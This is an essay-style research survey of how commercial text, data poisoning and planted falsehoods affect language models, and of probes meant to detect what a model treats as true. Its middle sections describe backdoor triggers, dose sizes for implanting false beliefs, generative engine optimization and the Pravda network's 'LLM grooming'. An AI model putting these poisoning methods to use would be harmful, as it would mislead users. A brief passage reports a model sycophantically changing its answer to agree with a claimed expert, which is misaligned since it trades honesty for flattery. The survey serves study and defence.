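Product pages, announcements, spam and "about" pages together made up 18.8% of the text before filtering. The FineWeb-Edu filter reduced their share to 8.6%, and the DCLM filter reduced it to 5.1%. Some of this text isn't commercial, since the product pages include university course descriptions and the announcements include those of charities and government agencies. But the total leaves out a good deal of commercial text. The classification doesn't record whether anyone paid for a page, so a sponsored post may count as a personal blog, and an affiliate's list of the ten best mattresses as a listicle, a format that the filters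 barely reduced.

Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used a different classification and web corpus. They found 421 billion tokens of advertisements and commercial sites in English, about 15% of the total across their nine main categories.

Counting lines instead of pages gives a much lower figure. In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) used GPT-4o mini to label 328,472 lines from FineWeb, a corpus that had already been through standard filters. The model labeled 2.2% of the lines as promotional or spam. This figure is probably low partly because a page that sells something can consist mostly of ordinary descriptive sentences.

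The way developers collect pages also affects how much advertising ends up in the training text. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) found considerably more promotional text in a general crawl of British websites than in a corpus of pages that Reddit users had voted for. Simple filters miss some of it. *Fanar* (2025), a report on an Arabic model, found that advertisements and pages written to rank highly in search results had passed the first two stages of filtering. The developers then added a classifier for educational value and kept only about a fifth of the text.

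### Does commercial text make models less accurate?

In the most direct experiment on training, Myntti and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, most of them on a single kind of text, and gave them nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model trained only on advertisements and commercial sites averaged 39.3%, compared with 45.7% for a model trained on the natural mixture of texts. On one set of difficult science questions, the advertising model did worse than random guessing.

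This is weak evidence that advertising misleads models. A model trained only on song lyrics and poems scored even lower, at 35.8%, presumably because lyrics contain little science rather than because they are deceptive. None of the nine tests measured whether a model repeats misconceptions. Developers also don't train on advertisements alone, and the researchers didn't test the effect of removing only commercial text from a normal mixture. Text with a commercial purpose may even be useful, since the model trained on opinion, which includes reviews, scored 44.7%, one of the better results.

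Other evidence suggests that large models can tolerate a lot of poor text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) filtered a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl in five ways, the strictest of which kept about 2% of it. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters, after enough training, did best on the unfiltered sample, which included advertisements. Adding documents with their words in random order could improve these larger models further.

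However, Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well the models predicted other text. A model could get better at this while becoming more likely to repeat a manufacturer's claims. The researchers also briefly checked Common Crawl's accuracy by having GPT-5 mini judge whether pages supported or contradicted the answers to exam questions. For medical genetics, they found an average of 2.8 supporting pages and 0.23 contradicting pages per question. But few companies can make money by disputing these answers, so the ratio may be much worse for questions about whether a supplement works.

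No published experiment seems to have tested whether advertising in pretraining makes a model less truthful. Researchers could train two models on the same corpus, but replace the commercial pages in the second model's copy with an equal amount of non-commercial text on the same subjects. They would then ask both models about products that independent trials have tested, such as supplements and skin creams, and about subjects that nobody advertises. If advertising makes models less truthful, the second model should answer more accurately than the first, mainly on the product questions.

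A cheaper experiment could isolate the effect of selective praise. Researchers would invent a thousand products, give each a complete set of test results, and fine-tune a model on pages that report only the good results. Every sentence on those pages would be true in the invented world. The researchers could then ask the model how well each product works, and repeat the experiment with pages that disclose a payment from the manufacturer.

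### Do models recommend the brands that advertise most?

There is more evidence about which brands models prefer. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) describes one explanation, which is that models recall brands in proportion to how often their names appear in pretraining text. If frequency were the only factor, a company could get models to recommend it by filling the web with its name.

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) found that 102 models most often answered Nike when they had to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when she asked for a recommendation and then which brand they would pick. The most common answer changed in this way in 26 of 42 product categories, usually from a market leader to a smaller or more specialised brand.

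Part of this preference comes from pretraining. Parikh gave the base version of Tulu 3, an open model, the start of a sentence about well-known web browsers, and it continued with Chrome in 10 of 20 attempts. When the sentence began "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20. The model had apparently learned which brands appear in advice as well as which appear most often.

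Post-training then strengthened the preference. In direct preference optimization, developers train a model on pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model has judged better. In three open models, this stage raised the probability of choosing the favored brand over the market leader by 11 to 24 percentage points. The training pairs contained almost no brand recommendations. In 260,000 pairs used for one model, Parikh found only three in which the better answer to a request for advice named the favored brand. Parikh suspects that models learn more general preferences from the models that judge the answers, because the effect extends beyond brands. For example, one model became much more likely to choose pesto over ketchup.

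These results are evidence against a simple link between the amount of advertising and a model's recommendations, but they don't rule out commercial influence. Shops and affiliates may have written much of the running-shoe advice from which the models learned to associate Brooks with recommendations.

Data on advertising budgets is also hard to interpret. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) compared the recommendations of six models with several measures of each brand's visibility. The number of Google searches for a brand predicted recommendations best, and advertising spending added relatively little to what the other measures predicted. But advertising is one reason people search for a brand, so accounting for searches could hide much of advertising's effect.

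Letting a model search the web doesn't seem to weaken its tendency to favor popular brands. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, collected 19,200 answers to Italian shopping questions from three systems, including GPT-5.5, with and without web search. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. This may be partly because models sometimes search for brands they learned about in training. On travel questions, GPT-5.5's first search included 45% of the most popular brands that it went on to mention, but only 7% of the least popular.

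Popular brands may simply be better, so Monaco and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept the product the same. They gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one of them. The page ranked 0.44 places higher under its real brand and product names than under invented ones. The pages were in the prompt, but only training could have taught the models which brand was real, so the advantage came from training. When the page carried another real company's name, it ranked about equally well whether that company was famous or fairly obscure.

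Such preferences may matter most when a model has little other information. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models nearly always chose well-known brands when products were otherwise identical, but not when the products differed in quality. A new company could therefore overcome its disadvantage by improving its product's specifications or by exaggerating them.

### Which pages influence a chatbot that searches the web?

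Retrieval may expose a chatbot to more affiliate text than training does. German researchers tracked the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. According to 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*, most high-ranking reviews used affiliate marketing. Slashdot's post of the same title quotes their finding that only a small portion of all product reviews on the web use it. A corpus drawn broadly from the web should contain a smaller share of affiliate reviews than the first page of search results. The problem may be shrinking, since Search Engine Roundtable quotes the researchers saying that Google had somewhat less affiliate spam than when they started.

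When a web page is in the prompt, its relevance to the question seems to influence a model more than signs of care do. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and found that relevance affected which page a model followed considerably more than style did. References and a confident tone tended to make no difference or to make a page less convincing. This should help search-optimised pages, because their writers choose the words that buyers type into a search engine.

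Some companies now go further and rewrite pages so that chatbots will be more likely to cite or recommend them, which is called generative engine optimization. This affects chatbots through retrieval, and most simple methods don't work well. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes a benchmark of about 1,900 queries in which only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area significantly helped a page. The gains shrank as more competitors used the same methods. Some newer systems that learn how to rewrite pages have achieved substantial gains, but their tests generally fix the candidate pages in advance, so they don't show whether a search engine would have found the page.

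Monaco and colleagues tested three ways of rewriting a page without changing its facts, such as adding headings or using a more authoritative tone. On average, rewriting raised a page's rank by only 0.02 places, about a twentieth of the effect of a real brand name. They point out that authoritative marketing had overcome the advantage of established brands in earlier work, but that the rewritten pages in that work included unverified or invented clinical claims. If invented evidence raises a page's rank and honest rewriting barely does, sellers have a reason to invent evidence.

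They also no longer need people to read their pages, because a page can now have an effect through a chatbot (*GEOHunter*, 2026). Older search spam tried to attract visitors by raising a page's ranking, which usually meant running or hacking websites and building links between them. The newer pages can stay online long after the chatbot has answered, and developers may then collect them for the next training corpus.

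## How much planted falsehood does it take to change a model?

Planted content is text that someone publishes to change what AI systems say. Few developers publish their training corpora, so researchers measure the effect of planted content by adding known amounts of false text to training data and comparing the resulting model with one trained on clean data.

### Small doses and hidden triggers

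Alber and colleagues planted medical falsehoods in training data in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to their figures, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the model produced 4.8% more harmful content when vaccine misinformation from about 2,000 articles replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%. NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, describes the increase in the risk of medical harm as significant.

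The percentage makes the dose look smaller than it was, because most of a corpus has nothing to do with vaccines. If one token in 10,000 came from text about vaccines, that text would total ten million tokens, and the planted articles would equal a tenth of it. A model that matches the frequency of claims should respond to this share, not to the share of the whole corpus.

A result from the same year seems to show that even less is enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Planting 250 documents worked at every size, while planting 100 did not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

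But these documents taught the models a response to a trigger rather than anything about the world. The models learned to produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of it doesn't give the model conflicting examples. A false claim about vaccines, however, competes with all the other text about vaccines, and a larger corpus usually contains more of it. The number of documents needed to change a belief may therefore grow with the corpus, even though the number needed for a trigger doesn't. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents for each false fact, although that was in fine-tuning.

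### Planted preferences

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested something closer to a belief. They trained models from scratch on web text that included short passages favouring one company over a rival (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna). They gave each model pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they praised, and recorded which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no preference would favour the promoted company in about 50% of pairs.

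The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score, compared with a clean model of the same size. Post-training used ordinary chat and safety examples with no planted text.

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% planted | Base model, 0.1% planted | After post-training, 0.001% planted | After post-training, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
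| 150M | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260M | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709M | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3B | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the lowest dose, larger base models were affected more. This may be because they trained on more text, so the same percentage contained more planted tokens (about 26,000 for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest). If so, the amount of planted text mattered as well as its share, as Souly and colleagues found for triggers.

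Post-training removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The remaining two or three points could be noise, since there were only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies. It isn't clear whether post-training erased the preference or only stopped it from showing on this test. The planted claims were also mostly opinions about products, and even the largest model was tiny by current standards.

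Planted text also has to get into a corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated that the kind they studied could survive extraction and filtering on about 0.13% of crawled pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the corpus they examined. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. In one test, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, presumably because a claim can be reworded without losing its meaning.

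### Does a model act on a false fact?

All of these experiments judged a model by what it wrote or which sentence it preferred. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked whether a model that has learned a false fact also uses it to make decisions. They continued training eight models on sentences that gave countries the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each false fact had 1,000 sentences. They trained matched copies on the true capitals instead.

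The models then played a guessing game that had not appeared in their training. Each board lists eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. Without seeing the board, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A rule then picks the city that best fits the answers. Because the rule is fixed, two copies of a model can end up with different cities on the same board only if they answered differently.

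The first column of figures in the table shows how often each model preferred the false capital to the true one in a direct comparison. The other columns show how often the game ended with the false or the true capital.

| Model | False capital, asked directly | False capital in game, after true training | False capital in game, after false training | True capital in game, after true training | True capital in game, after false training |
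|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
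| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

The models chose the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time when asked directly. In the game, training on false statements made them only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more likely to choose it.

Part of the gap comes from the rule, which can correct one wrong answer. Four of the seven questions separate the true capital from the false one, and the false capital can win only if the model's answers favor it on at least three of them, or on two with a tie-break. But the gap also appeared in the answers to single questions. On questions that separated the two cities, the smallest Qwen model's answers favored the false capital 42.4% of the time after false training, compared with 27% to 29% after true training. The direct test closely resembled the training sentences, so the models may have learned the sentences better than the facts.

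Training on falsehoods lowered Gemma's accuracy by 26.4 points, but Gemma chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often, so many of its new wrong answers were other cities. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule can produce Madrid.

A model could also pass the direct test and still make worse decisions. After training with 500 sentences for each false fact, the smallest Qwen model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. But false training changed a correct choice to the false capital on 63 boards, and 26 of those boards involved these 15 cases. Two copies trained on true sentences differed in this way on only about three such boards.

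### Can true text repair the damage?

Tian and Rizoiu first tried to remove the false answers with further training that didn't mention the affected countries, but false answers rose from 121 to 146 of 165 prompts. Training on the true capitals fixed the direct answers. Models that had learned false capitals in place of true ones went back to preferring the true capital in at least 96% of comparisons, but they were right in only 10.8% of games. Random guessing would score 12.5%, and models that had never seen the false sentences scored 88.4% after the same training.

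This striking failure comes from only three runs of one model. The false capital made up less than half of the wrong choices. The models' yes-or-no answers had become almost random, which looks more like damage to their ability to answer such questions than a hidden belief in the false capital. When the false sentences had appeared beside the true ones during training, as they would on the web, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Llama and Gemma models did badly after corrective training even if they had never seen the falsehoods, so the extra training itself may have caused their poor results.

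Extra training also explains most of a decline in general knowledge. After learning false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. But its score was only 0.3 points lower than after the same amount of training on true capitals.

### A false story about bushfires

Real misinformation usually tells a story rather than changing one word. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters, but had charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text, then asked the copies for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

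The models trained on misleading posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for those trained on corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. Ten of the 12 prompts never mentioned arson, and 13 of the 15 assertions came in response to these. Only seven of the 15 gave the false number, 183. A fact-checker who searched for that number would have missed the other eight, including one that said 13 people had been arrested for arson.

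The researchers varied the number and the wording of the posts separately to find out which taught models the story. When passages used the phrase "arrests for arson", models asserted such arrests in 58% of answers if the passages gave the correct number, 24, and in 67% if they gave 183. When passages described charges over deliberately lit fires, models never asserted arrests for arson, even if the number was wrong. A model can therefore learn a false story from text in which every figure is correct.

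Models also gave the false number less often as training went on, but related errors did not decrease. Between an early and a late point in training, the replies that gave 183 as the number of people charged fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. Tian and Rizoiu also checked each reply against two thresholds, 50 and 100 people, both well above the true figure, and wrong results rose from 78 to 86 of 96. But models trained on neutral text were wrong 68 times and those trained on corrected posts 48 times, so much of this error didn't come from the false posts.

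The bushfire experiment covers one family of claims, with three training runs for each kind of text. The number of false assertions ranged from two to eight out of 12 across runs. The passages made up 1.76% of the training text, which is 1,760 times the share in Alber and colleagues' vaccine result.

### How firmly can a model hold a false belief?

Unlike the game, the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted affected what models did. A model taught that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F used this temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven. It also allowed for hotter ovens when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget.

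The training text may explain the difference. Tian and Rizoiu trained their models on bare sentences about capitals, while Slocum and colleagues used thousands of varied documents describing a world in which the false fact was true and had sensible consequences. Slocum and colleagues found that this variety was an important reason their models applied the fact to new tasks. Like Krestnikov's coherent errors, the documents give a model a consistent set of statements to learn.

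They also tested whether the beliefs survived a challenge. In some tests, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. In others, a second model argued against the belief over four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs survived, and the model's replies sometimes cited details from the invented documents to support them. More reasoning didn't correct the beliefs either. A Qwen model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was 450°F.

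How fully the model adopted a planted falsehood depended heavily on its plausibility. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, ranging from believable recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. Probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods caught most of them but missed the most plausible, including every false event dated after the model's original training data ended. Nothing in that data could contradict those events.

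It should therefore be easier for a campaign to plant a false claim about an obscure or recent event than about something that thousands of pages describe correctly.

### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to plant content is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The network has no connection with the newspaper Pravda (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*). It has 150 web domains and published about 3.6 million articles in a year, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

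The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic. It inferred the purpose partly from how hard the sites were for people to use. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, stated the aim more directly when he told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Studies of how much the network has affected AI systems have reached very different figures.

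The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). In its tests, ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Moscow-based network 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, they identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in the remaining cases.

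The audit looked at the chatbots' answers, and it's impossible to tell from an answer alone whether a claim came from a search or from training. Some of the chatbots cited the network's articles, which points to retrieval, and Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data instead. Bergmanis and colleagues, who removed the network's sites from TildeOpen's corpus, also cite the 33% figure to support filtering training data.

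### Missing coverage or manipulation?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025). Working from two countries, they repeatedly put 13 questions based on Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited one described the claim as unverified or disputed.

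The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference from NewsGuard's figure. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, not publishing all of its prompts, and including in its figure some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard, but others concerned well-known claims that many news outlets had debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine.

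All 34 citations of Pravda sites came in answers to NewsGuard's questions or to similarly specific ones, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

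This is good evidence about retrieval, but it doesn't show whether the network has influenced training, because a model could repeat a claim it learned in training without citing anything. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims, while Copilot produced nearly all the Pravda citations, so most of the false answers didn't link to the network. They could have come from training, other websites or guessing, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully rule out guessing.

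Manipulation can also exploit missing coverage. Lawfare describes how Russian campaigns spread a story across fringe sites until AI systems pick it up, which is easiest when nobody else has written about it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin news of every kind, whereas a campaign aimed at these gaps would concentrate on obscure stories. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps even if it doesn't target them.

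In the GDI study of October 2026, Claude and Mistral each repeated the false claim in about 70% of their answers. Every question concerned a data void, which helps to explain why this rate is so much higher. But Claude presented the claim as true in only 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34%).

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral once answered simply that Russia had taken the village, but when it was asked eight times, its answers ranged from outright denial to outright agreement. Russian state media reported the claim in July 2026, probably too late for either model's training data, so this example almost certainly shows an effect of retrieval.

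GDI also tried blocking 191 websites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in 30 of 34 answers without the block and in one with it. But about as many answers agreed with the claim, 10 without the block and 13 with it, though these numbers are too small to detect a modest change. Other sites may have repeated the same stories.

### How many people see these answers?

American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbot users in the European Union receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplies each country's population by the share of people who use chatbots for news, Ukraine's share of Google searches, and the average number of prompts per chatbot visit. It then assumes that 18% of the answers are Russian-influenced.

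The 18% is the share of 300 chatbot answers that cited Russian state media or other sources linked to the Russian state in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. A third of the questions were leading, and another third demanded support for a pro-Russian view. For neutral questions, the share was 11%, which would reduce the estimate to about 308,000 answers a month.

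The American Sunlight Project calls its estimate conservative, mainly because it assumes that each person asks a chatbot about news only once a month. That assumption could easily make the figure several times too low. But a chatbot may cite a source without repeating a falsehood, such as when it cites a Russian ministry to report what the ministry said. The estimate is also weak evidence about the Pravda network, because only two of the links that Maristany de las Casas found led to the network's sites. Citations are evidence of retrieval, so the estimate doesn't measure any effect of training.

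### Has planted content changed a deployed model through training?

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the Pravda network's pages in Common Crawl, a major source of training text, and reported signs that language models have taken in the content. The content may also reach models through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect the articles that relied on them.

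A false claim's presence in Common Crawl is not enough on its own to change a model, because developers discard most of what they collect and any one claim may make up a tiny share of what remains. Olmo 3's developers had 9.7 billion web documents after removing duplicates. If all 3.6 million articles from one year of the Pravda network remained in a collection of that size, they would make up about 0.04% of it, which is within the range that Graf and colleagues tested. But the articles cover many stories, and a false claim that appeared in 100 of them would be in only about one document in 100 million.

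A hundred documents would probably make no difference if thousands of other pages contradict their claim, but if nobody else has written about it, the model would have nothing else to learn from. Data voids could therefore matter in training for the same reason they matter in retrieval, although 100 documents may be too few for a model to learn the claim at all.

None of the audits tested this. Researchers could first ask models about the network's claims with web search switched off, and compare models whose training data ended before and after each claim appeared. A stronger test would be to train two copies of an open model, one with the network's pages and one without. Tilde would be well placed to run this comparison because it has already identified many of those pages to remove them.

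## Is the learned signal truth, or something that usually goes with it?

A model that has learned a planted falsehood may represent it the same way it represents a fact. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to false claims they had implanted in a model. The probes classified the implanted claims as more like true statements than false ones. They had apparently learned to detect what the model treats as true, which is usually but not always true.

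The same doubt applies to any internal feature that researchers call "truth". True statements tend to be ones that most texts support, that experts accept, that models assign high probability and that sound authoritative. A probe that tracked any of these properties could do well on a list of simple facts. To distinguish them from truth, we need to test the probe on false statements that have these properties and true statements that lack them.

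| Statement | True? | Most texts agree | Experts agree | Model finds it probable | Sounds authoritative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Human cells have 48 chromosomes (in text from before 1956) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The adult human hand comprises 31 bones | No | No | No | No | Yes |

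The first row assumes, as before, that seven in ten writers repeat the myth. The second row concerns the number of chromosomes in human cells, which biologists believed for over 30 years to be 48, until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46 in 1956. The third statement is true but improbable. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that after "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country. The last statement reads like an anatomy textbook but is false, because a hand has 27 bones.

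Only the chromosome example separates truth from expert opinion. Researchers can seldom test cases where experts are wrong today, because they rely on expert opinion to label their statements. If experts were wrong about 1% of the statements in a test, a probe that tracked expert opinion perfectly would score 100%, while one that tracked the truth perfectly would score 99%.

### A probe trained without labels

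Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turned each question into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. From each "Yes" text they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" texts, and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word. They then trained the probe to minimise

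(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²,

where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities the probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" texts being true. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the datasets. On the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. On GPT-J, the only model built like today's chatbots, CCS was right 61.7% of the time.

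They also tried to mislead the models by starting prompts with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS scored 82.1% with the normal prompts and 83.8% with the misleading ones, so the model seemed to retain the right answers even when it gave wrong ones. But the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes mainly from one model. The datasets also included film reviews, where the "true" answer was whether the reviewer liked the film.

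### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations. The probe was right 50% to 57% of the time, where 50% is the lowest possible score. At the model's last layer, it gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the CCS formula as well as truth does.

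Probes trained with labels also had trouble with negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on affirmative statements about other subjects, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions. Adding the original scientific facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to between 53% and 60%.

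Levinstein and Herrmann accepted that more varied training data might fix this, but they objected more generally that researchers can label only statements whose truth they can settle. On such statements, "true" coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to check online" and "accepted by scientists", so a probe could learn any of these. Logical consistency doesn't single out truth either. The probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both also add up to 1. A probe that assigned the first to a sentence and the second to its negation would meet the consistency condition without tracking truth alone.

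They left open whether models have beliefs. They argued that keeping track of the truth might help a model predict text, so whether a model does this is an empirical question.

### Two directions instead of one

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simpler, more carefully chosen statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95% accurate at judging whether translations of Spanish words were correct. The probes would be very unlikely to transfer this well if they had learned a cue specific to numbers.

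They also checked whether the probes were detecting probable text. They took text that made no factual claims, ended each passage with either the most likely token or the 100th most likely, and trained new probes to tell the two endings apart. These probes were good at separating true from false statements in the Spanish translations, where probability and truth had a correlation of 0.95. But they did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tended to be less probable than false ones. The truth probes must therefore have detected something besides probability.

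In another test, Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction to the 13-billion-parameter model's activations while it judged false statements. This moved its verdict 85% of the way to its verdict on true ones. But a direction learned from probable text moved it 70% of the way, so this test distinguishes truth from probability less clearly. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their results can't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

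Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes fail on negation. They approximated the activations for a statement as

*a* = *μ* + *τ* **t**_G + *τp* **t**_P.

Here *μ* is the average for the topic, *τ* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction **t**_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, while **t**_P points from false to true for affirmative statements and reverses for negated ones.

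A simple probe trained only on affirmative statements will find the sum **t**_G + **t**_P. Among negated statements, however, true and false ones differ along **t**_G − **t**_P. How well the probe separates them depends on

(**t**_G + **t**_P) · (**t**_G − **t**_P) = |**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|².

If the two directions are equally strong, the probe can't separate them. If **t**_P is stronger, the probe gets them backwards, which could explain scores as low as 37%.

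Training on both kinds of statement isolates **t**_G. A probe built this way was about 94% accurate on new topics and equally accurate on 104 clear-cut replies from role-play scenarios. In one scenario, an estate agent hides a termite problem. The model had read about the termites in the prompt, so detecting this lie required comparing the reply with the prompt rather than with facts about the world.

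*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a probe's accuracy on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. The choice of layer matters too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that probes trained on affirmative statements got negated ones almost entirely backwards in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, but classified them well in the middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, so probing too early a layer can't explain their results. However, they used an older model, which fits Bao and colleagues' explanation.

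### How far do truth probes generalise?

Most newer studies score a probe by how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means it ranks every false statement above every true one.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes transferred well between definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and fiction. The transfer to fiction suggests that the probes don't track only truth about the world. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counted as true, and a probe that accepts this sentence is tracking what a book says.

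The same probes scored only about 0.55 when a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on every kind of statement did well on all of them, so some direction separates true from false in all of them. But pushing the model's activations along that direction made its answers slightly worse, so the model may not rely on it to answer truthfully.

Probes also do worse when a model has to calculate. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82.

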